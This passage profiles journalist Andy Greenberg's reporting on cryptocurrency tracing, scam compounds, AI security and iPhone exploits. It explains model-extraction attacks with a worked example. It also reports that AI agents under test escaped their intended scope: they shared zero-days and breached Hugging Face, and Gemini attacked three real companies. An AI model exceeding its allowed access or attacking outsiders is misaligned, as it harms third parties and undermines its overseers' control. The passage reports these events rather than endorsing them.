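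Greenberg had bought marijuana on Silk Road while reporting on it, so he asked Meiklejohn to try the method on him. In The Record's *Tracers on the stage* (2023), a panel discussion with two people from his book, he recalled that she found his transactions immediately. According to UC San Diego (2024), government investigators and tracing companies use variants of her team's algorithms every day.

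### The main investigations

Silk Road was the first big online drug market to use Bitcoin. Two of the federal agents who investigated it, Carl Force of the Drug Enforcement Administration and Sean Bridges of the Secret Service, stole bitcoins from it. Tigran Gambaryan, then an IRS agent, traced the stolen money. He said on the panel that people kept telling him Bitcoin was traceable, but he could not find anyone who had traced it for a criminal case. Force went to prison for six and a half years. Bridges got almost six, plus two more for another theft. Gambaryan now considers the case very simple, but it showed prosecutors, who dislike untried kinds of evidence, that they could use the blockchain in court.

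Mt. Gox, a Tokyo company, was once the world's largest Bitcoin exchange. It went bankrupt in February 2014 with most of its customers' bitcoins missing, and many customers suspected its chief executive. Michael Gronager, who co-founded Chainalysis, compared the company's database with the blockchain and found that between 600,000 and 800,000 more bitcoins had left one wallet than the database recorded, so somebody outside the company's system had been able to spend from it.

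The trail led to BTC-e, an exchange that asked its customers almost nothing about themselves and that Gambaryan was already investigating. He suspected that the thieves had set it up to launder what they stole. In July 2017 Greek police arrested Alexander Vinnik, a Russian whom the United States accused of running BTC-e. In 2023 US prosecutors charged two other Russians with stealing about 647,000 bitcoins from Mt. Gox, though no court has tried anyone for the theft. The prosecutors also accused one of the two of helping to run BTC-e, which fits Gambaryan's theory. Vinnik pleaded guilty to a laundering conspiracy in 2024 and returned to Russia in a prisoner exchange in February 2025.

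AlphaBay succeeded Silk Road and grew much larger, with more than 200,000 users and 40,000 sellers by the Justice Department's count. The case began in the federal prosecutors' office in Fresno, California. The first lead came from a mistake: the site had once sent new users a welcome message with its founder's personal email address in the hidden header. The address belonged to Alexandre Cazes, a Canadian living in Bangkok. Investigators then used the blockchain to connect AlphaBay's income to his accounts at exchanges. Thai police arrested him in July 2017, and he died in custody a week later, apparently by suicide.

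Welcome to Video was a site that sold child sexual abuse videos for Bitcoin. The IRS and its partners had arrested 337 people in 38 countries by October 2019, and police had rescued at least 23 children. Many customers had paid from exchange accounts in their own names. In PYMNTS's *Bitcoin’s Murky Trail Across Dark Web Gets Some Light*, the head of IRS Criminal Investigation credits tracing with finding both the administrator and his server in South Korea. This slightly overstates the role of tracing, because the administrator had also left the server's network address in the code of the site's pages. A South Korean court sentenced him to 18 months, and another refused to extradite him to the United States.

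The best support for Greenberg's argument about permanence comes from the cases of two people who stole bitcoins from Silk Road while it was open. One, whom court papers call Individual X, kept about 70,000 for seven years. IRS investigators found the thief, partly through records from BTC-e's servers, and the thief handed over the bitcoins in 2020 and avoided prosecution. The other, James Zhong, stole about 50,000. Agents found them in late 2021 on a device in a popcorn tin, when they were worth $3.36 billion.

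### Reception

The book was a New York Times Editors' Choice. Eagle Eye Books quotes the newspaper's reviewer as writing that each of the book's main cases "unfolds like a compact mystery". net.wars called it highly readable. Stewart Baker, who interviewed Greenberg for Lawfare's *The Cyberlaw Podcast*, also admired the book but thought its real protagonists were Chainalysis and its competitors.

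The book's evidence has a weakness because Greenberg relied heavily on agents and a company that had good reason to describe their successes. People in that position rarely volunteer cases in which they traced the wrong person. Greenberg told CyberScoop that he did not want to write "merely cheerleading for law enforcement", and he made Meiklejohn the book's conscience for that reason.

Wired published the chapters on Welcome to Video in April 2022 as "The Crypto Trap". They won the 2023 Gerald Loeb Award for feature writing, according to Talking Biz News' *LA Times wins Loeb Award*, four years after Greenberg's award for the NotPetya article. Another finalist was a ProPublica story about traffickers who force their victims to run online scams, a subject Greenberg later covered.

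### Error rates in court

Critics of commercial tracing tools object that nobody outside the companies that make them knows how often the tools are wrong. The main test so far has been the trial of Roman Sterlingov, whom the United States accused of running Bitcoin Fog. Bitcoin Fog was a mixer, a service that pools its customers' bitcoins and pays out different ones to hide where the money came from. Money Laundering Watch's *Blockchain Analysis and Related Expert Testimony Admissible in Criminal Trial* (2024) puts the sum he allegedly laundered at $400 million. Prosecutors relied partly on Reactor, Chainalysis's main program.

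The defense hired Jonelle Still, an investigator at the rival tracing company CipherTrace, who wrote that Chainalysis's attributions were "unverifiable" and pointed out that no standards body oversees such companies, as Fortune (2024) reported. Sterlingov's lawyer called the software "junk science". A Chainalysis witness had testified that she knew of no scientific study of the software's accuracy. The lack of known studies mattered because, under the official notes to the federal rule on expert witnesses, judges should get an estimate of a method's error rate where possible, as Norton Rose Fulbright's *When blockchain analytics meet the Daubert test* explains.

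Judge Randolph Moss admitted the evidence in February 2024. He reasoned that much of what the software does only saves time, and that anyone could check a particular group of addresses against the public blockchain by hand, given hours of work. The jury convicted Sterlingov, who received twelve and a half years in prison. The federal appeals court in Washington upheld the conviction on September 25, 2026, and found the forensic evidence reliable enough, according to Law360's *DC Circ. Backs Bitcoin Fog Crypto Mixer Conviction*.

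Moss had a good answer to the word "unverifiable", but being able to check a result doesn't show how often such results are wrong. The rates that Meiklejohn and colleagues published apply to their own rule and to Bitcoin as people used it in 2013. They warned that the rule might stop working if habits changed.

Greenberg told Ducklin that a probable match is often enough for a subpoena, and that if there are only a few candidates the police can check them all. That is a reasonable defense of using tracing to find leads, though each wrong guess exposes an innocent person's financial records. The argument is weaker when prosecutors present the match itself to a jury. In most of the book's big cases, investigators also had a confession, a seized server or the stolen money, so a conviction did not depend on the software alone.

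### Financial surveillance

Police need legal authority to demand an exchange's records, but anyone can read the blockchain, including an employer or a hostile government. A dissident who publishes an address for donations also reveals the addresses of her donors. Greenberg told Ducklin that tracing was "in some ways, mass surveillance", but that it did not weaken anyone's security. Police caught the users of Welcome to Video without breaking Tor or encryption. He sees this as an argument against laws that would force companies to build backdoors into encrypted messages, since investigators can often find another way in.

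Greenberg told CyberScoop that Meiklejohn meant her research almost as a public service announcement and never wanted to be one of the hunters. Gronager and Gambaryan were more comfortable with the results. On the panel, at Chainalysis's own conference, Gronager said that cryptocurrency had never really been about anonymity, and that few people used the coins designed for it. Gambaryan argued that Bitcoin's inventor had wanted to free people from banks, not to hide drug purchases, and called the public ledger "the best of both worlds". But low demand for private coins doesn't show that other users have agreed to let strangers examine their payments. Both men also had a stake in the answer, since Gronager sold tracing software and Gambaryan had left the IRS to work for an exchange.

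Greenberg is undecided about financial privacy. He thinks it is reasonable to want it, but that criminals will abuse any tool that provides it. He has given different answers about whether such a tool exists. He told Ducklin it was safer to assume that nobody could be anonymous with cryptocurrency, and he expected the investigators to win. He told CyberScoop the same month that untraceable money was becoming possible again.

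Whether a payment can be traced depends partly on the currency. Monero mixes each payment with others, but Greenberg has seen a leaked presentation in which Chainalysis told Italian police that it could usually find a usable lead. Zcash can hide the sender, receiver and amount with zero-knowledge proofs, which let a user prove that a payment is valid without revealing its details. Greenberg found no evidence that anyone could trace those payments.

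Tracing can often show investigators which gang received a ransom or which North Korean hackers robbed an exchange, but they cannot arrest people whose governments protect them. Greenberg said that for ransomware, tracing mostly provided "a front-row seat" to watch Russian criminals get rich.

### Inside a scam compound

Police kept making arrests with this method after the book came out. In 2025 they used cryptocurrency payments to find suspected users of Kidflix, another child-abuse platform (McGrath, 2025). By then Greenberg was working on a kind of online crime in which the person committing it may also be a victim.

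In June 2025 Greenberg received an email from a computer engineer in a compound in the Golden Triangle region of Laos. The man, who asked to be called Red Bull, was one of thousands of people forced to run romance scams. The workers pose online as a new friend or lover and persuade the target to hand over money, often as a cryptocurrency investment. Red Bull had also written to other news outlets, human rights groups and police, but only Greenberg replied, according to Online Journalism Awards' *He Leaked the Secrets of a Southeast Asian Scam Compound*.

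Greenberg first had to work out whether he could trust Red Bull, a process Longreads singled out when it recommended the story. The two then talked almost every day on Signal, an encrypted messaging app, and planned how Red Bull could leak material safely and get out. Red Bull sent dozens of scripts and training guides, secret photographs, and enough information about his bosses to chart who reported to whom. He also recorded 100 minutes of his screen as he scrolled through the office's WhatsApp chats, which Wired turned into 4,000 pages of logs. He eventually got home to India, where Greenberg met him that November.

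As with earlier leakers, encryption hid Red Bull's messages but could not protect him from a boss who looked over his shoulder. His leak showed who typed the messages to victims and whether those people were free to leave. An investigator can't learn this from a victim's payment alone, though following it on the blockchain may lead to the accounts of the people who profit.

The story won the Online Journalism Award for technology reporting by a medium-sized newsroom, and the judges praised Greenberg's restraint and his attention to his source's safety. That care was necessary because Greenberg had acted as Red Bull's confidant and security adviser while reporting on him, and bad advice could have gotten him killed.

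## How AI entered his reporting

In September 2016, Greenberg wrote two Wired stories about machine learning, software that learns a task from examples. A feature on Jigsaw, an offshoot of Google, described an attempt to train software to recognize abusive comments online, which would help moderators who could not read everything. "How to Steal an AI", published at the end of the month, was closer to his usual security reporting and covered attacks on AI itself.

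### Copying a model by asking it questions

Model extraction means copying a machine-learning model using its answers to queries. In 2016 Amazon and other companies let customers train a model on company servers and pay for each prediction. Someone who only bought predictions could not look inside the model. Florian Tramèr, then at the Swiss university EPFL, and four colleagues at American universities showed that the predictions alone often contained enough information to rebuild it.

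To see why, suppose a bank's model estimates how likely an applicant is to repay a loan. It starts from a base score, adds points if she owns a home and subtracts points if she has ever missed a payment. A standard formula, p = 1/(1 + e⁻ˢ), turns the total score s into a probability p. The attacker knows the formula but not the points, so he solves it for the score, s = ln(p/(1 − p)).

He first asks the model about an applicant with no home and no missed payment. It returns 27 percent, which corresponds to a base score of about −1. A homeowner with no missed payment gets 73 percent, or a score of 1, so owning a home adds 2 points. Someone with a missed payment and no home gets 1.8 percent, or −4, so a missed payment subtracts 3. He can now calculate the result for a homeowner with a missed payment, about 12 percent, without asking the model. Working out a model of this type with a thousand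 inputs takes about 1,001 questions.

Tramèr's team copied several common kinds of model almost perfectly, including models on services run by Amazon and BigML, a smaller company. Copying one of the Amazon models took 650 queries. The researchers found that extraction could still work, with more queries, if a service tried to prevent it by giving only a yes or no without the probability.

BigML objected to the article. Greenberg had emailed the company before publication to ask about the threat to security or privacy. BigML says it replied at length within 24 hours, but the article stated that it had not responded. According to Atakan Cetinsoy (2016) in *Hype or Reality?*, a post on BigML's blog, Wired then added a short paragraph summarizing the reply.

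BigML's main argument was that nobody on its service had anything to steal in this way. Its customers could already download their own models and paid nothing extra for predictions, and the only hidden models on offer were the ones the researchers had put there. BigML also called many of the results obvious, arguing that anyone who looks up enough air fares can imitate an airline's pricing, whatever software the airline uses. It added that complex models are much harder to copy, that it could detect and slow down the large number of queries needed, and that the law already deals with copied software.

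BigML was probably right about its own customers, and the article should have included its answer from the start. But Cetinsoy also wrote that the research might matter for Amazon and Microsoft, which did charge for predictions, and used this to recommend BigML's pricing over theirs. Later research went beyond simple models. cleverhans' *In Model Extraction, Don't Just Ask 'How?'* (2020) described an attack on small neural networks that produced a copy equivalent to the original. Even a rougher copy saves the thief money, because the thief can use the stolen answers instead of paying people to label examples by hand.

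### The Bondu toy

In January 2026 Greenberg wrote about an AI product that leaked data without anyone attacking the AI. Bondu makes stuffed animals that talk with children. Two security researchers found that they could log in to the company's web console with an ordinary Google account and read about 50,000 chats. HotHardware's *AI Toy Privacy Fumble Exposes 50,000 Private Chat Logs With Kids* reports that the console also exposed names, birth dates, family details and the children's preferences.

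A login normally checks who the visitor is, then whether that person is allowed to see the content. Google can do the first check for any website, but the website has to do the second itself. Bondu's console evidently let in anyone who passed the first check, so the researchers did not have to hack anything. Bondu closed the console quickly after they got in touch, and said it had found no sign that anyone else had misused it.

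Web developers were making this mistake long before chatbots. AI increased the amount of private material behind the login, since an ordinary stuffed animal doesn't keep a transcript. Bondu's published safety claims concerned how the toy behaved, but a toy that says nothing unsuitable can still expose everything a child tells it. Malwarebytes' *An AI plush toy exposed thousands of private chats with children* (2026) pointed out that the claims did not mention security or privacy.

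### North Korean hackers with chatbots

In April 2026, Greenberg and his Wired colleague Matt Burgess reported on a North Korean group that used commercial AI tools to steal cryptocurrency. Marcus Hutchins, the British researcher who stopped the WannaCry malware in 2017, did the research for Expel, a US security company. Greenberg had published a long profile of him in 2020. In *Inside Lazarus*, Hutchins (2026) named the group HexagonalRodent and was highly confident that it worked for the North Korean state.

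The group targeted programmers who build cryptocurrency software. Its members posed as recruiters, offered well-paid jobs and sent applicants a coding test, which is a normal step in hiring. The test contained malware that collected passwords and information about cryptocurrency wallets. Some of the recruiters claimed to work for fake companies that had websites, LinkedIn staff profiles and, in one case, a legal registration in Mexico. Hutchins thought years of layoffs in the industry had made many programmers less likely to question an offer.

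Expel began investigating in October 2025, when some of this malware turned up on a customer's network. The researchers found several web pages that the hackers used to manage their victims, and rebuilt the pages with invented data to see how they worked. One page appeared to let managers track how much each team and each hacker had brought in. The hackers then misconfigured the database behind that page, and Expel obtained its contents. The database listed 26,584 wallets from 2,726 infected computers. Its labels suggest 31 hackers in six teams, though Hutchins was not certain that each label stood for one person.

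Hutchins found signs of AI at several stages. The group used ChatGPT and Cursor, an AI coding tool. It also used AI to design websites for fake companies and to make portraits of invented executives. The hackers accidentally leaked some of the prompts they had used to generate code for two new hacking tools. That code was also full of emojis, which programmers seldom bother to type. The group also asked AI models to look for malware in its own coding tests, probably because some applicants had used AI to find it and then publicly exposed the fake recruiters.

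It is less clear how much AI contributed to the thefts. The group's two main pieces of malware had been around for some time, and their authors had disguised the code, so Hutchins could not tell whether AI had helped write them. He described the group's use of AI as heavy, but OpenAI told Expel that it had seen only "limited ChatGPT usage" and no new capabilities, and that its models had refused or redirected the more openly malicious requests. Both accounts could be true, since the group used several companies' tools. Cursor blocked the user.

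The $12 million in the story is the most the group could have taken in the first three months of 2026. The database listed the wallets' balances but no private keys, so Expel could not tell which wallets the group could empty. It also marked many wallets as protected by a separate hardware device, which the hackers probably could not get past. Expel tried to work out the actual losses but gave up, because the wallets held thousands of different tokens and most of the transfers went to new addresses. Expel did confirm that money from at least 13 wallets had reached a known North Korean address. That address had received about $1.1 million since 2023, possibly including money from other operations.

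At least one retelling dropped this caution. OECD's *North Korean Hackers Use AI Tools to Steal $12 Million in Cryptocurrency* (2026), an AI incident database entry with an AI-written summary, states that the hackers stole about $12 million. Even the full sum would be only about $4,400 for each infected computer. The group made its money by infecting many computers, and it could do this with far less skill than Sandworm needed to attack the Ukrainian grid.

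In the report, Hutchins changed his mind about whether AI would make malware much easier to write. He had argued that it would not, because models learn from well-documented techniques, which security software already detects. HexagonalRodent mostly avoided detection by attacking people's own computers, many of which run no such software. To Hutchins's surprise, expensive corporate security products did not catch the malware at first either, partly because it resembled a programmer's normal work. He concluded that the malware was "neither novel nor particularly evasive, but it is effective".

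### Was AI's role really mundane?

Greenberg and Burgess judged that AI's role in hacking at that point was more mundane than the fears about it, which were then at a peak. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) had reported in late March that the AI company Anthropic was privately telling US officials that its next model would make large-scale cyberattacks much more likely that year. Anthropic announced the model, Claude Mythos, on April 7, two weeks before Expel's report, and at first gave it only to selected organizations. According to CSIS's *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, Mythos had by itself found and exploited zero-days in every major operating system and web browser. Greenberg and Burgess's judgment was therefore about what attackers were doing with the tools available to them, rather than what the best model could do.

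Over the next few months, AI models broke into real companies while being tested. The models were working as agents, which use software tools to carry out many-step tasks by themselves. Security Now!'s *Models Go Rogue & ExploitGym* (2026) recounts how OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, in July. OpenAI was running a new benchmark that ranks models by how well they exploit software flaws. Two OpenAI employees explained the incident in August at Black Hat, a large security conference in Las Vegas. According to notes on their talk in *Black Hat USA 2026*, the agents had set up a message board inside a system for storing software, shared zero-days there, and breached Hugging Face by accident.

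That month, the newsletter tl;dr sec reported in *Anthropic and Meta Agents be Hackin'* that models from Anthropic and Meta had also hacked outsiders during tests. In September, Google confirmed a case from May. Its Gemini model was supposed to attack a fictional company's simulated network, but it got access to the internet and attacked three real companies. McKay (2026), in *Google's Gemini Hacked Three Companies in May*, noted that the same testing firm, Irregular, had been involved in similar incidents at OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta.

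The companies had given these models hacking exercises, so the incidents reveal little about what criminals were doing. But they show that agents could break into a real company without a person choosing the target or directing each step, which goes far beyond a chatbot helping someone with a fake website.

Criminals were soon using agents too:

- **June:** Kashif (2026), in *Amateur Hacker Used Claude And OpenAI Agents To Hack 14 Companies*, wrote about research on a hacker with little experience who had agents do much of the work.
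- **September:** A criminal's group of agents took thousands of login credentials in under six hours, according to The Hacker News' *Autonomous AI Agents Compromise Thousands of Credentials in Under Six Hours* (2026).
- **October:** A researcher watched a Chinese-speaking hacker break into the websites of more than 100 companies over a couple of weeks, as Claims Journal's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Bucks* (2026) reported. Deccan Chronicle's *How One Hacker Used AI Agents And A Few Thousand Dollars* (2026) gives an estimated cost of about $5,000, or less than $50 per company.

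The day after the October report, *Powerful new AI models are behind a growing wave of cyber attacks* (Forlini, 2026) described hackers as turning into "AI agent babysitters".

The judgment reasonably described HexagonalRodent, whose members still chose the victims, talked to them and ran the thefts. It would not have held as a forecast for the rest of 2026, and readers who found the article reassuring would have had to change their minds by autumn. But Greenberg and Burgess were writing about the present, so the later cases don't show that they made a mistake. It is unclear how much harm the new attacks did. Counts of websites and stolen passwords don't show what the victims lost, and a widely used estimate of NotPetya's damage took more than a year to appear.

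### Two iPhone hacking tools

AI is only part of Greenberg's recent work. In March 2026, between the Bondu and HexagonalRodent stories, he was covering Coruna and DarkSword, two tools for breaking into iPhones. He discussed both in an interview on TWiT's Tech News Weekly (*Tech News Weekly 429 Transcript*, 2026).

iPhone hacking had been so uncommon that he compared it to a "rare unicorn". Governments mostly used it against a few selected people, such as activists, journalists and opposition politicians, because every extra victim raised the chance of discovery and a patch. Russian spies used Coruna and DarkSword much less carefully. They planted the tools on Ukrainian websites, where a visit from a vulnerable iPhone was enough to infect it.

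DarkSword combined six flaws to get from the browser to the rest of the phone. Within minutes, it copied photos, passwords, notes and health data. It also took the credentials for any cryptocurrency wallets, which is odd for a spying tool, and Greenberg thought the spies might have been stealing on the side. He said he could not fully explain how the technique worked.

Greenberg was most disturbed by how easily others could reuse DarkSword. The Russians had left the code readable on the infected sites, with the developer's comments explaining what each part did. According to Google, hackers had already used it against people in Turkey, Saudi Arabia and Malaysia as well as Ukraine, and Greenberg expected it to reach the United States. It worked on iOS 18 but not on the newer iOS 26, so it was not a zero-day. But perhaps a quarter of iPhones still ran the older system, partly because many owners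 disliked the new design, and Greenberg told them to update anyway.

Coruna, the more sophisticated of the two, probably came from the United States. Its developers wrote in English, and it shared features with an earlier tool that Russia had blamed on the US government. TechCrunch then reported that Trenchant, part of the US defense contractor L3Harris, had made Coruna. After it leaked, Russian spies used it, and so did criminals who stole cryptocurrency from Chinese users. Greenberg asked whether it was safe to spend taxpayers' money on hacking tools that foreign spies and criminals could end up using.

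That question goes back to his 2012 story about Vupen, and NotPetya, which spread with the help of the NSA's EternalBlue, was already one answer to it. In Greenberg's account of the iPhone tools, the danger came from skilled programmers, a leak and careless spies, and AI had no role. His July 2026 article on the water war game was also mainly about hackers breaking into physical infrastructure. By then, much of the security industry was more preoccupied with AI. In *Postcards From Las Vegas*, Plaskett (2026) found talks and vendors' booths at Black Hat that August "heavily skewed towards AI".

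### His stated views on AI

Greenberg has plainly stated his views on zero-day sales, cyberwar and encryption backdoors, but he does not appear to have taken a public position on how dangerous AI is or how governments should regulate it. The judgment he published with Burgess was only about how hackers were using AI in April 2026. He also does not appear to have commented publicly on Mythos or the agents that escaped from tests.
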